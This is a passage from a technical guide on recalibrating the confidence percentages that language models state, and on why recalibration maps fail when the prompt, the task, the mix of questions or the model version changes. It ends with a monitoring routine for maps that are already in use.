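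The wording of the prompt most clearly affected the share of replies without a usable number, which was 1.8% with one wording and 10.7% with another. For Gemma-2-2b, the share rose from about 21% with the original wording to 59% with the worst one. Afrin and Shihab record such replies as 0.5, so a new wording can change what a 50% in the data means, because most of the 50s may now be failures to answer in the right format.

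### A new scale or a new order

A new response scale changes which percentages the model can state. If the 200-answer example used a scale from 0 to 10, the model could not state 95%, and the 60 answers it gave at 95% would have to move to 9 or 10. If they all moved to 10, 90 of the 120 answers at 10 would be right, or 75%, while the old Platt map gives 81%. If they all moved to 9, 64 of the 100 answers at 9 would be right, while the old map gives 61%.

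The conversion back to percentages can add an error of its own. Dai and Wang convert a number c on a scale from l to u with

(c − l)/(u − l).

When a prompt asks for confidence on a scale from 60 to 100, rescaling the answer to 0 to 100 turns a written 95 into 87.5%. This is correct if the model uses 60 to mean no confidence, but the models tested mostly kept writing numbers near 100. If a model writes 95 out of habit on both scales, the Platt map fitted before the prompt changed gives 68% for the 0 to 100 scale and 58% for the 60 to 100 scale.

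A new scale can also break the format of the reply. Kim and Kang first asked for a probability between 0.0 and 1.0, then used a shorter prompt that asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. With the second prompt, Llama-3-8B often left out the label before its probability, and only 26% of its replies passed Kim and Kang's stricter rule for reading the number. For each of the other four models, at least 99% of replies passed.

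The order in which a model gives its answer, reasoning and confidence can matter more than the scale, because the order can change accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 28% to 80%, but its stated percentages hardly changed. A recalibration map fitted to replies without reasoning would convert those percentages to about 28%. For the step-by-step replies, that would be about 50 points too low, a much larger error than in the SciQ illustration.

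Asking for the confidence in a second turn had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. It raised ChatGPT's ECE on SciQ by about 11 points, so a recalibration map fitted on one-turn replies would probably leave the two-turn percentages about 11 points too high.

### Rating an answer that the user supplies

Some systems ask a model to rate an answer that it didn't write in that conversation, for example to check another model's work. Kim and Kang tested stated confidence in this case on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets. They started the model's reply with a supplied answer and let the model write only the probability, without telling it who wrote the answer. The procedure itself had little effect, since 97% of the percentages stayed the same when they supplied the model's own earlier answer.

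The wording of a correct answer did affect the stated confidence. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer. Where the main form differed from the first alternative, models gave the main form 15 points more confidence on average. Over all TriviaQA questions, the difference ranged from 3 points for Llama-3-8B to 22.5 for Qwen3.5-9B. Familiarity may explain it, since the main form matched the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases and the alternative in only 18%. A recalibration map doesn't remove such differences. In the 200-answer example, if a model states 95% for one form of a correct answer and 80% for another, the Platt map converts these to 68% and 53%.

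Stated confidence also separated right answers from plausible wrong ones poorly. Kim and Kang compared the reference answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The reference got only 5.6 points more on average. It got more confidence in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. Counting ties as half, the right answer wins

0.32 + ½ × 0.46 = 0.55

of these comparisons, close to the 0.5 of a coin flip. On TriviaQA, supplying the first alternative form instead of the main one even reversed the average difference, and the wrong answer got 1.9 points more. Clearly unsuitable answers, taken from other questions, averaged only 18%, so the models did react to what they were rating.

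When the same models rated their own answers in the usual way, their average AUROC was 0.70. Part of that score probably comes from telling easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help when both answers are to the same question. The supplied pairs also came from harder questions, which the models themselves answered correctly only 24% of the time, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

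On questions it had answered wrongly, the model rated its own wrong answer 4.4 points higher than another model's wrong answer, and about as high as the reference. Since the prompt didn't name an author, the model may have been agreeing with what it already believed, not favoring its own work. Either way, it is poor at catching its own misconceptions. Kim and Kang advise calibrating such a check on answers from the same source as those it will rate, which rules out reusing a map fitted on the model's own answers.

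### Carrying a map over

Kim and Kang mainly found that changing the text before an answer changes the answer's token probabilities enough to affect whether those probabilities or the stated percentages look better. In a side check, they fitted recalibration maps to token probabilities from one such text and applied them to those from another. In all 20 combinations of model and question set, the Brier score was worse than with a map fitted on the second text, by 0.05 to 0.15 on average.

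There seems to be no published test of the same kind for stated confidence. Papers that vary the prompt either fit new maps or fit none. An earlier study by Xia and colleagues, *Influences on LLM Calibration*, compared four prompt styles on 12 models, but took stated confidence from only one of them. There also seem to be no such tests for changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before a conversation), earlier messages in the conversation, or sampling temperature.

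In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), adding a short approving, critical or irrelevant remark before the prompt consistently raised the model's stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the model's internal probabilities. Users often praise or criticise a model mid-conversation, so a map fitted on isolated questions may give percentages that are too high in those conversations. Asking the model to make its stated confidence match its internal probabilities did not significantly change its average stated confidence or the correlation.

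Dai and Wang told GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster and saw almost no change in how informative its confidence was. They also raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, and 88% of the model's numbers on the 0–100 scale were still multiples of 5. Neither check shows whether the model's accuracy at each stated percentage stayed the same.

Sampling could make a map inaccurate even if the model's answers didn't change. At temperature 0, a model that slightly prefers 95 to 90 writes 95 every time. At temperature 1, it writes 90 for some of the same answers by chance. If those answers are right just as often as the rest, the old Platt map gives them a confidence that is 7 points too low.

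### Checking the map after a change

The safest approach is to ask the model the calibration questions again with the new prompt and refit the recalibration map. This takes less work than the first round of grading because only answers that have changed need new grades. It also immediately reveals any replies that no longer contain a percentage.

If nearly all the answers are the same as before, the user can detect a change in the average stated confidence without any new grading. Accuracy can't have moved much, so the average output of the old map should stay where it was. If it falls from 67% to 58%, the map is now about 9 points too low on average. Refitting only the offset of a Platt curve, which is a single number, would correct that average. An unchanged average is weaker evidence that the map still works, because errors at different percentages can cancel out. The user should therefore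 also compare accuracy at the most common percentages and the AUROC before and after the change.

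## When the task or the mix of questions changes

A calibration map can fail when the questions change, even if the prompt and the model stay the same. In the 200-answer example, the model was right on 70% of the answers to which it gave 95% confidence. On harder questions, it may still state 95% but be right much less often. How much of the old map is still usable depends on whether the new questions change only the share of right answers, or also the percentages the model states when it is right and when it is wrong.

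### If only the difficulty changes

Write A for the model's accuracy. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer stated at c is right are

P(right | c) / P(wrong | c) = [P(c | right) / P(c | wrong)] × [A / (1 − A)].

The factor in the first pair of brackets compares how often the model states c when it is right with how often it states c when it is wrong. Suppose the new questions are harder, but right answers get each percentage as often as before, and so do wrong answers. That factor then stays the same, and only the accuracy changes, from A to A′. In logarithms,

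new log-odds = old log-odds + logit(A′) − logit(A).

A Platt map therefore keeps its slope, and its offset changes by the same amount as the log-odds of accuracy. If accuracy in the 200-answer example fell from 66.5% to 40%, its log-odds would fall from 0.69 to −0.41, so the offset would drop by 1.09, from −0.47 to −1.56.

| Stated confidence | Platt map at 66.5% accuracy | Platt map at 40% accuracy |
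|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81% | 58% |
| 95% | 68% | 41% |
| 90% | 61% | 34% |
| 80% | 53% | 27% |
| 50% | 38% | 17% |

Keeping the old map would give values about 25 points too high on average. The formula also works for a lookup table or a step function, because it applies to the log-odds of any calibrated output. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it has no offset to adjust.

The stated percentages barely change when accuracy falls. In the example, stated confidence averages 92.9% on right answers and 87.2% on wrong ones, so when accuracy falls by 26.5 points, the overall average falls only from 91% to 89.5%. In principle, a user could calculate the new accuracy from that drop without grading any answers. But if the average moved by one point for any other reason, the calculated accuracy would be off by 17 points.

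So somebody has to grade a small number of answers from the new task. The formula requires only the overall accuracy on that task, which can be estimated to within about 10 points from 100 graded answers. In the example, a 10-point error in that estimate would shift the corrected value for a stated 95% by about 10 points.

### If right and wrong answers change too

Questions that exploit common misconceptions break the assumption, because a model may state as much confidence in a misconception as in a fact. Suppose accuracy on such questions is 40%, and the model states each percentage for the same share of its right answers as of its wrong ones. Answers at every stated percentage are then right 40% of the time, but the formula would still convert a stated 100% to 58% and a stated 50% to 17%.

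The assumption can also fail in the other direction, when a model lowers its percentages on hard questions. The old map then corrects for overconfidence that the model has already reduced.

Two checks can expose a failure of the assumption that right and wrong answers each keep their old distribution of stated confidence. If the assumption holds, AUROC must stay the same, because it depends only on those two distributions. The average stated confidence must also stay between the old averages for wrong and right answers, which are 87.2% and 92.9% in the example. Checking this average doesn't require grading the new answers. Failing either check by more than chance rules out the assumption, but passing both doesn't prove it.

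Results on the AUROC check were mixed for the eleven small models in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.579 on the ARC science questions and 0.581 on TruthfulQA, although its accuracy was 88% on one and 69% on the other. Gemma3-12B's AUROC rose from 0.509 to 0.640, a change too large for chance to explain.

### One model on two tasks

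Shen's fitted temperatures for those models differ greatly between the two question sets. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best T was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Using the ARC temperature on TruthfulQA would barely change the model's percentages, leaving them about 21 points too high. Using the TruthfulQA temperature on ARC would turn a stated 95% into 58%, although the model is right on 88% of ARC questions.

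The T of 8.94 probably exaggerates the difference. A T of about 3.6 would bring a stated 95% down to the model's 69% accuracy on TruthfulQA, so answers stated at 100%, which have extreme log-odds, may have pushed T up. For Gemma3-4B the values of T were 3.24 and 57.8, but its accuracy on TruthfulQA was below 50%, and temperature scaling cannot lower a confidence from above 50% to below it.

Shen also tried sharing temperatures, using the 14 combinations of model and question set that temperature scaling can fit. The first row below averages the raw errors Shen lists for those 14 combinations.

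| Correction | Mean ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 0.224 |
| One temperature for everything | 0.157 |
| One temperature per task | 0.155 |
| One temperature per model and task | 0.072 |

One shared temperature achieved less than half of the possible improvement, and a separate one for each task added almost nothing. Shen concludes that knowing the task helps little, while knowing the model halves the error. The comparison omits a temperature for each model that serves both tasks, which is the case that matters when someone gives the same model new work. The gap between 0.97 and 8.94 suggests that such a temperature would do badly.

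Confidence cut-offs carried over even less well. For five models, Shen took the cut-off that kept the error rate within 20% on ARC and used it on TruthfulQA. All five models' error rates exceeded 20%, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

| Model | Share of TruthfulQA answers accepted | Error rate of accepted answers | Error rate of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 21.5% |
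| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 32.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 49.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 58.8% |

Four of the five cut-offs accepted nearly every answer, so the accepted answers were wrong about as often as the full set. Fitting a separate temperature for each task before applying the cut-off brought Gemma3-12B to within a point of the limit, but the cut-off then accepted only 35% of its answers. Separate temperatures hardly changed the result for Llama3.1-8B or the two Qwen models, and they left Gemma3-4B with no accepted answers.

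### Transfers that helped

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, found that Platt maps fitted on one question set and applied to another reduced the average error in every case. They measured how confident an answer sounded, not a stated percentage. Five open models answered questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and the reading-comprehension set SQuAD 2.0. Three language models rated how confident each answer sounded, and Yeh and colleagues fitted a Platt map to the ratings. Another model then rewrote each answer with phrases such as "probably" to match the corrected confidence, and the three raters judged the new wording.

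The table gives the average reduction in ECE, using a version of the measure that treats each answer's confidence as a spread of values.

| Map fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.045 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.039 | 0.137 | 0.129 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.073 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
| *ECE before any map* | *0.206* | *0.316* | *0.369* |

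The map from TruthfulQA did slightly better on SQuAD than SQuAD's own map. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to the models being overconfident on all three sets, by 5 points on MMLU, 29 on SQuAD and 36 on TruthfulQA. They think a correction transfers when the models err in the same direction on both tasks, and that a set with a large error produces a stronger correction than a set with a small one.

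Even if both tasks need lower confidence, a map fitted on one can make calibration worse on the other by correcting too much. Suppose the map lowers confidence by s points and the new task needs a reduction of t points. The remaining error is |t − s|, which is smaller than t only if s is less than 2t. Going from TruthfulQA to SQuAD reduces the error from 29 points to about 7. Going from TruthfulQA to MMLU should turn 5 points of overconfidence into about 31 points of underconfidence, yet the reported ECE fell. Rewriting the answers may have reduced the overcorrection, if answers with added hedges still sounded more confident than the map's output. A map applied directly to stated percentages would not benefit from this effect.

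Ma and colleagues observed the overcorrection when they transferred recalibration maps between GSM8K and GSMHard, which has the same kind of arithmetic problems with larger numbers. Their confidence scores were token probabilities of the final answer, not stated percentages. The figures below are the ECE of the raw scores plus the changes they report.

| Model | Map carried | ECE, no map | ECE, isotonic | ECE, temperature |
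|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K to GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSMHard to GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K to GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSMHard to GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 |

Both models were overconfident on both sets. Maps fitted on the easier set improved calibration on the harder one, although they corrected too little of the overconfidence. Maps fitted on the harder set corrected far too much on the easier one, which made calibration worse in three of four cases. The exception was temperature scaling for Qwen3-4B, whose fitted temperatures on the two sets were similar (3.90 and 4.48).

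When a recalibration map has to be fitted on one task and used on another, fitting it on a somewhat easier task is safer, because the map then usually removes only part of the overconfidence and doesn't create underconfidence.

### Altered input text

The questions can also stay the same while their text changes, for instance when a new source of customer messages brings more typing errors. Khan and Misri altered the input to their small classifier in six ways, including typos, missing punctuation and truncation. Capital letters did the most harm. Accuracy fell from 68% to 50%, and the average ECE over groups of questions rose from 0.170 to 0.260. A histogram map fitted on the clean text lowered the ECE to 0.169, while one fitted on the capitalised text lowered it to 0.116, so the old map gave 63% of the benefit of a new one. Capitals probably affect a large language model less than this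 classifier, so the 63% is only a rough guide.

Khan and Misri also fitted temperatures on six of their seven question sets and tested them on the seventh. This lowered the average ECE from 0.143 to 0.099, compared with 0.073 when they fitted on questions from every set. The carried-over temperatures made calibration worse on two of the seven sets. One program had generated all seven sets, so the temperatures would probably work even less well on unrelated tasks.

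### Forecasts that are too cautious

On forecasting questions, a model states the probability of an event, such as a candidate winning an election, and the correction may have to move probabilities away from 50% instead of toward it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches for news, makes ten separate forecasts and combines them. Finally, the system applies Platt scaling with a fixed slope of √3 (about 1.73) and no offset, which is equivalent to temperature scaling with a T of 0.58. This changes a forecast of 60% to 67%, 80% to 92%, and 20% to 8%. The step improved the Brier score, and the paper reports that it brought the system level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction.

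Averaging is one plausible reason those forecasts had to be moved further from 50%. If one forecast is 90% and another is 50%, their average is 70%. An average is never further from 50% than the individual forecasts are on average.

A later paper, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), applied the same correction to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with news search on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. The Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. These were single forecasts, not averages of ten, which may be why they had no excess caution to remove, though neither paper tests this explanation.

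The information available to the model may matter as much. Without search, *AIA Forecaster* had a Brier score of 0.361 on 64 prediction markets that had just closed. Always saying 50% would have scored better, at 0.25, so pulling those forecasts towards 50% would have helped. With search, the score was 0.100. A slope fitted to forecasts made with search could make forecasts worse when the search fails, and a fixed slope from another system should be tested on resolved questions before it is used.

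Correcting forecasts one at a time can also make them contradict each other. If a model gives three candidates 50%, 30% and 20%, multiplying each forecast's log-odds by √3 changes these to 50%, 19% and 8%, which add up to only 77%. Yuan and colleagues found that the correction increased their measure of such contradictions by 28%.

### Separate maps for groups of questions

A recalibration map can become inaccurate when the mix of questions changes, even if no question gets harder. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in its answers about both history and law, but is right on 80% of the history answers and 50% of the law answers. With equal numbers of each, a single map turns 95% into 65%. If law grows to four fifths of the questions, the correct value falls to 56%. Separate maps for history and law would have stayed accurate, because neither depends on the mix.

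A single map can also hide errors that cancel out. Khan and Misri's classifier was overconfident by 22 points on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 5 points on questions with three to five, yet the ECE over all questions was only 0.073. Using one temperature for all questions raised the ECE to 0.173 because the two groups needed opposite corrections. Using a separate temperature for each group lowered it to 0.039.

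Separate maps for groups, like separate maps for models, can change the ranking of answers because each map keeps the order only within its own group. In Khan and Misri's tests, a single cut-off aimed at a 10% error rate accepted 6.9% of answers before temperature scaling by group and 46.3% afterwards, with an actual error rate of 10.5%. Using the original confidences with a different cut-off for each group accepted 45.4%, so almost all of the benefit came from treating the groups separately.

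The simpler version of *QA-calibration*, by Manggala and colleagues, groups similar questions and answers and fits a binned map for each group. It then adjusts the stated confidence of a new answer using the map for that answer's group. Forming the groups requires no graded answers, but fitting the maps requires enough of them in every group.

*Multicalibration* allows groups to overlap, so an answer can count as both "medical" and "contains a date". The aim is to make the percentages right within every group at once. A typical procedure finds a group and a confidence level where the average confidence differs from the accuracy, shifts those confidence values by the difference, and repeats until no large gap remains. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) forms the groups by clustering or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt and answer. Each graded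 answer helps to correct every group it belongs to, so fewer graded answers are needed. It must be possible to assign a new answer to its groups without knowing whether it is right.

The choice of groups matters. *Confidence is Not Universal* suggests separating reasoning tasks from retrieval tasks, which involve finding or copying information. Training models to state better confidence carried over between tasks within each group. Training on retrieval tasks did not carry over to reasoning, and mixing the two groups damaged both calibration and accuracy. These experiments tested training, not maps fitted afterwards, but they suggest that a single map would work poorly for both arithmetic and document search.

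Having more groups also leaves fewer grades for each, so chance errors in the groups' maps could put answers in the wrong order and lower AUROC. Pulling the maps of small groups towards a shared curve reduces this risk.

### A new task without grades

*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) trains a separate model on many graded mixtures of questions. Given a few ungraded examples from a new mixture, this model predicts how accurate the answers above each confidence cut-off will be. Its cut-offs met accuracy targets of 85, 90 and 95% more often than cut-offs calculated directly from the same examples and their grades. A handful of grades is too noisy to locate a cut-off, while the trained model can use what it learned from similar questions. The approach suits an organisation that already has graded answers on many subjects.

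Agreement between a model's answers can replace grades entirely. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) have the model answer each question twice and record only whether the answers match. They then use isotonic regression to predict the rate of agreement from the confidence score of one answer. A single match is weak evidence, but over many questions the share of matches at each score estimates how often the model would repeat its answer. Once the regression is fitted, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

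This cut the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069 over 36 combinations of model and question set. A version trained on real grades reached 0.051. Zollo and colleagues did not fit such a map to stated percentages, which had a raw ECE of 0.268, but the method accepts any score, so it should work for stated percentages too.

Like other recalibration maps, these work less well when the task changes. Applying a map fitted on one set of mathematics problems to another raised the ECE of token probabilities from 0.101 to 0.140. Refitting on the new task requires only extra replies, so there is little reason to reuse an old map. The greater danger is a model that repeats the same mistake, because its two answers agree and the map treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. Questions built around misconceptions, like those in TruthfulQA, therefore still require a small graded sample.

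## When the model version changes

A new version of a model can need the opposite correction from the old one, even on the same task. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues fitted separate scaling temperatures for Claude 2 and its successor, Claude 3 Sonnet, on their three labelling tasks. A temperature above 1 makes the stated probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme.

| Task | Claude 2, sampling at 0 | Claude 3, sampling at 0 | Claude 2, sampling at 1 | Claude 3, sampling at 1 |
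|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (2 labels) | 1.12 | 0.64 | 1.17 | 0.63 |
| Emotion (6 labels) | 1.26 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.88 |
| Massive (60 labels) | 1.53 | 1.67 | 1.60 | 1.33 |

On IMDB film reviews, Claude 2's percentages were slightly too high and Claude 3's were too low. Claude 3's temperature raises a stated 90% to 97%, while Claude 2's lowers it to 88%. Claude 3 labelled 94.2% of the reviews correctly and had a raw ECE of 5.2%, so if it was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 89%. Claude 2's temperature would lower that average to about 87% and widen the gap between confidence and accuracy from 5 points to more than 7. These last figures are calculated, because the researchers never applied one version's temperature to the other.

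The reversal on Emotion is less certain. Claude 3's fitted temperature of 0.83 lowered ECE on the test set but raised log loss. Since log loss has a single minimum, the temperature that minimises it on the test set must be higher than 0.83 and could be above 1. On Massive, Claude 2's fitted temperature would have suited Claude 3 fairly well. Changing Claude 3's sampling temperature from 0 to 1 moved the fitted temperature more than the update from Claude 2 had.

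The prompt also changed between the versions. Claude 2 received the instructions and the text to label in one message, while Claude 3 received the instructions in a separate system message. Part of the difference may therefore come from the prompt, though users often have to change the prompt when they upgrade the model.

Tian and colleagues tested Claude 1 and Claude 2 with the same prompts and found a smaller difference. When the models gave one guess, ECE fell from 0.265 for Claude 1 to 0.204 for Claude 2 on SciQ, and from 0.440 to 0.345 on TruthfulQA. If these errors were all overconfidence, a correction fitted to Claude 1 would leave Claude 2's percentages about 6 points too low on SciQ and 10 points too low on TruthfulQA. Without a correction, they would be about 20 and 35 points too high.

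The ranking measure on SciQ also rose, from 0.663 to 0.776. This measure rises with accuracy too, so the increase does not show how much better Claude 2's percentages separated right answers from wrong ones.

A new version may also state percentages that the old one rarely used. On GSM8K, o1's stated confidence averaged 100%, so a map fitted to its replies would have had almost no data for many of the percentages that the later o3 stated there.

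### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three ways in which an update can change a model's scores. They studied models that score research proposals, so applying their diagnosis to stated confidence is an analogy. They write the score that version v gives to a proposal x as

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v).

Here z(x) is a list of assessments of the proposal, such as its soundness and novelty, and w_v contains the version's weight for each. The offset b_v raises or lowers every total, and the increasing function g_v converts the total into a score.

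| What the update changes | Effect on the scores | Equivalent in stated confidence | Can a rising map repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin (b) | All move up or down, in the same order | Answers that used to get 95% now get 90% | Yes |
| Order (w) | Some pairs swap places | The less confident of two answers becomes the more confident | No |
| Resolution (g) | Nearly all fall on one value | Almost every answer gets 95% | No |

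If the new version ranks proposals in a different order, two proposals with the same old score can have different new scores, so no function of the old score can predict the new ones. If the new version gives the same score to proposals that the old version scored differently, a recalibration map receives only one value for them and gives them all the same recalibrated score.

The analogy is imperfect because Zhang and Yang kept the proposals fixed, while a new model version also writes different answers. They also wanted to know whether new scores could be matched to old ones. Recalibration instead matches percentages to accuracy, so a changed order is not always bad. If right answers get higher percentages than wrong ones more often than before, AUROC rises, and a newly fitted map will be more useful than the old one.

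### What three updates did to the scores

Zhang and Yang gave old and new versions of three open models the same prompts and the same 348 machine-learning proposals, derived from conference submissions. They used 48 of the proposals as a small test set, called anchors, which included 12 sound and 12 flawed proposals. They kept the other 300 as a pool. At each stage, they fixed the model files and the planned analysis before collecting scores.

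| Update | Average change on the pool, in standard deviations | Rank agreement between versions | Change in the top 30% | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

Kendall's τ measures rank agreement and is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The order also changes somewhat when the same version scores the proposals twice. Beyond the change seen in such repeats, the update changed an extra 12% of the top group for Qwen, 35% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral.

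Zhang and Yang classify Qwen's change as mainly one of origin and Gemma's as one of order. The new Gemma was stricter than its predecessor on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and more lenient on the third they had rated highest. It also separated sound anchors from flawed ones much better, so its new order was probably an improvement.

Mistral-Small 3.2 lost resolution, giving 93% of the pool the same score. It still wrote a different justification for each proposal, and when the prompt asked it only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed anchors than for the sound ones. It failed to turn that judgement into a number. Changing the sampling temperature made no difference, but rewording the prompt restored part of the spread. On 48 code-review items, the same version's scores still separated good work from bad. If a model starts stating nearly the same percentage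 for everything, rewording the prompt may likewise help and is worth trying before abandoning the version.

Recalibration partly corrected the old scores for the Qwen update. The test was to find the new version's top 30% of proposals without rescoring all of them. An isotonic map fitted on the anchors raised the F1 score against the correct selection from 0.777 to 0.833. When two selections are the same size, F1 is the share of proposals they have in common. Individual scores improved only slightly, with another kind of map reducing the average error from 0.833 to 0.811. On Gemma, every map did worse than using the old scores unchanged.

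Zhang and Yang also tested the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which made the scores stricter. The two versions put 33% of the pool on different sides of the selection cut-off. An isotonic map fitted on the anchors reduced this to 19%.

Jizhou Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, found that changing the model version shifted the overall level of ratings a lot and the order of papers moderately. On 183 randomly chosen conference submissions, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62% as acceptable and Opus 5.5 only 10%, and no paper moved up. On 57 other papers, the two versions' percentile ranks correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for two runs of the same version. Telling both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not help, and their acceptance rates then differed by 79 percentage points. Giving each version its own cut-off worked better. When each accepted its top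 30%, they agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 using their raw ratings.

The effect of an update is hard to predict from earlier updates. Of the eleven consecutive updates that Guo compared, six lowered the acceptance rate by 25 to 71 points and the other five changed it by at most 12. Newer versions are not reliably better. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), Llama 3.3 matched human survey data less well than Llama 3 and 3.1, though that comparison used only 14 pairs of survey questions.

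### Carrying a map from one model to another

Ma and colleagues also fitted maps to one model's token probabilities and applied them unchanged to another's, using the same arithmetic problems for both. The ECEs below are calculated from the raw values and the changes they report.

| Map fitted on | Applied to | Question set | ECE, no map | ECE, isotonic | ECE, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
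| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.113 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.304 |

Three of the four transfers helped at least slightly, but the fourth made calibration much worse. It applied Qwen's temperature of 3.90 to Llama, whose own was 1.82. The resulting calibration error of 0.824 equals Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, which suggests that the borrowed temperature pushed its confidence to nearly zero on every answer. A temperature that is too high spreads the probability over thousands of alternatives when it is applied to the scores of every token in the vocabulary. This can't happen with stated percentages, because temperature scaling never moves a stated 95% below 50%.

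Qwen got 94% of the GSM8K problems right, and its scores were probably almost all near the top of the scale. Its isotonic map would then have had very little data for the lower scores that Llama produced. The same failure could happen with stated percentages if a new model version starts to write 80% where the old one wrote 95%.

No published study appears to have fitted a map to one version's stated percentages and applied it unchanged to the next version. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) comes closest. It trains a companion that estimates whether a model's answers are right. Companions from one stage of the model's training also worked on answers from other stages, with an AUROC between 0.869 and 0.893 and an ECE between 0.092 and 0.119. They were less consistent on models that had a different kind of training. This is encouraging for small updates, but a trained companion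 uses far more information than a curve with one or two fitted numbers.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trains a predictor on graded answers from many models. Such a predictor could be a usable starting point for a new version before anyone has graded that version's answers.

### Upkeep, step by step

Until someone tests old recalibration maps directly on new model versions, it is safest to assume that any update could make them inaccurate. The following routine adapts Zhang and Yang's audit to stated confidence.

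1. **Pin the version.** Request a dated version of the model, not a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer one, and store that date with the map. Users of open models can fix the exact file of weights. Dated versions of commercial models offer a weaker guarantee, because only the provider can see whether the weights have changed.
2. **Keep a fixed graded set.** Store the questions, reference answers, raw replies and grades. About 200 questions from the real task are enough for a first check.
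3. **Rerun it before switching.** Put the same questions to the new version with the same prompt and settings. Run the old version again too, while it is still available, to see how much its replies vary by chance.
4. **Check the number of distinct values.** Count the replies without a usable percentage, the different percentages and the share at the most common one.
5. **Check the order.** Compare the AUROC of the two versions.
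6. **Check the level.** Apply the old map to the new version's percentages and compare its average output with the new accuracy. Then make the same comparison at each common percentage.
7. **Keep, refit or withdraw the map.**

| Result on the graded set | Action |
|---|---|
| The old map matches the new accuracy overall and at the common percentages | Keep it |
| The level has moved, but AUROC is still clearly above 0.5 | Refit |
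| AUROC is close to 0.5, or nearly every answer has the same percentage | Withdraw it and try another prompt or another source of confidence |

Zhang and Yang also check resolution first, then order, then level, but their thresholds don't carry over well to stated confidence. They advise against using a new version if more than half of its scores share one value. Gemini 3.1 Pro would fail that test because it wrote 100 on 68.4% of questions in an earlier experiment. Comparing the new version with the previous one is more informative. Their test for order would also have flagged all three open-model updates, including Qwen's, if applied to the whole pool. The difference between a moved origin and a changed order is therefore a matter of degree.

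Suppose the model in the 200-answer example is updated. On the same questions, the new version states 95% for 150 answers and gets 120 of them right, and it states 90% for the other 50 and gets 35 right. The old Platt map turns these percentages into 68% and 61%, which average 66% over all 200 answers, but 77.5% of the answers are right. With 200 answers, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 6.5 points, so the old map's percentages are too low for the new version.

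Refitting the map would raise the two values to 80% and 70%. But the new version states only two percentages instead of five, and the AUROC has fallen from 0.64 to 0.55, though 200 answers are too few to establish that drop firmly. The refitted map would have a Brier score of 0.173, barely better than the 0.174 from giving every answer 77.5%. The answers have improved with the update, but the stated percentages are now nearly useless for deciding which ones to check.

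A newer model may also have seen the questions in a fixed set during training. When Guo gave models only the titles of 60 papers with published decisions, Opus 4.6 recognised one and Opus 5.5 recognised 28. If a model similarly recognises the graded questions, it will be more accurate on them than on new questions, and the refitted map will give percentages that are too high. Keeping the set private and regularly replacing part of it with recent questions reduces this risk.

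### Watching for changes that nobody announces

Some changes come without notice. A provider may alter a model but keep its name, or users may start to ask different questions. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a tool from industrial quality control, to detect such changes. The chart needs only the corrected percentages and the grades.

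The user first chooses a change that would matter, such as a halving of the odds that an answer is right. For each newly graded answer, the program calculates

W = ln [ P(outcome if the odds have changed) / P(outcome if the map is still right) ]

and updates a running total that never falls below zero:

S_new = max(0, S_old + W).

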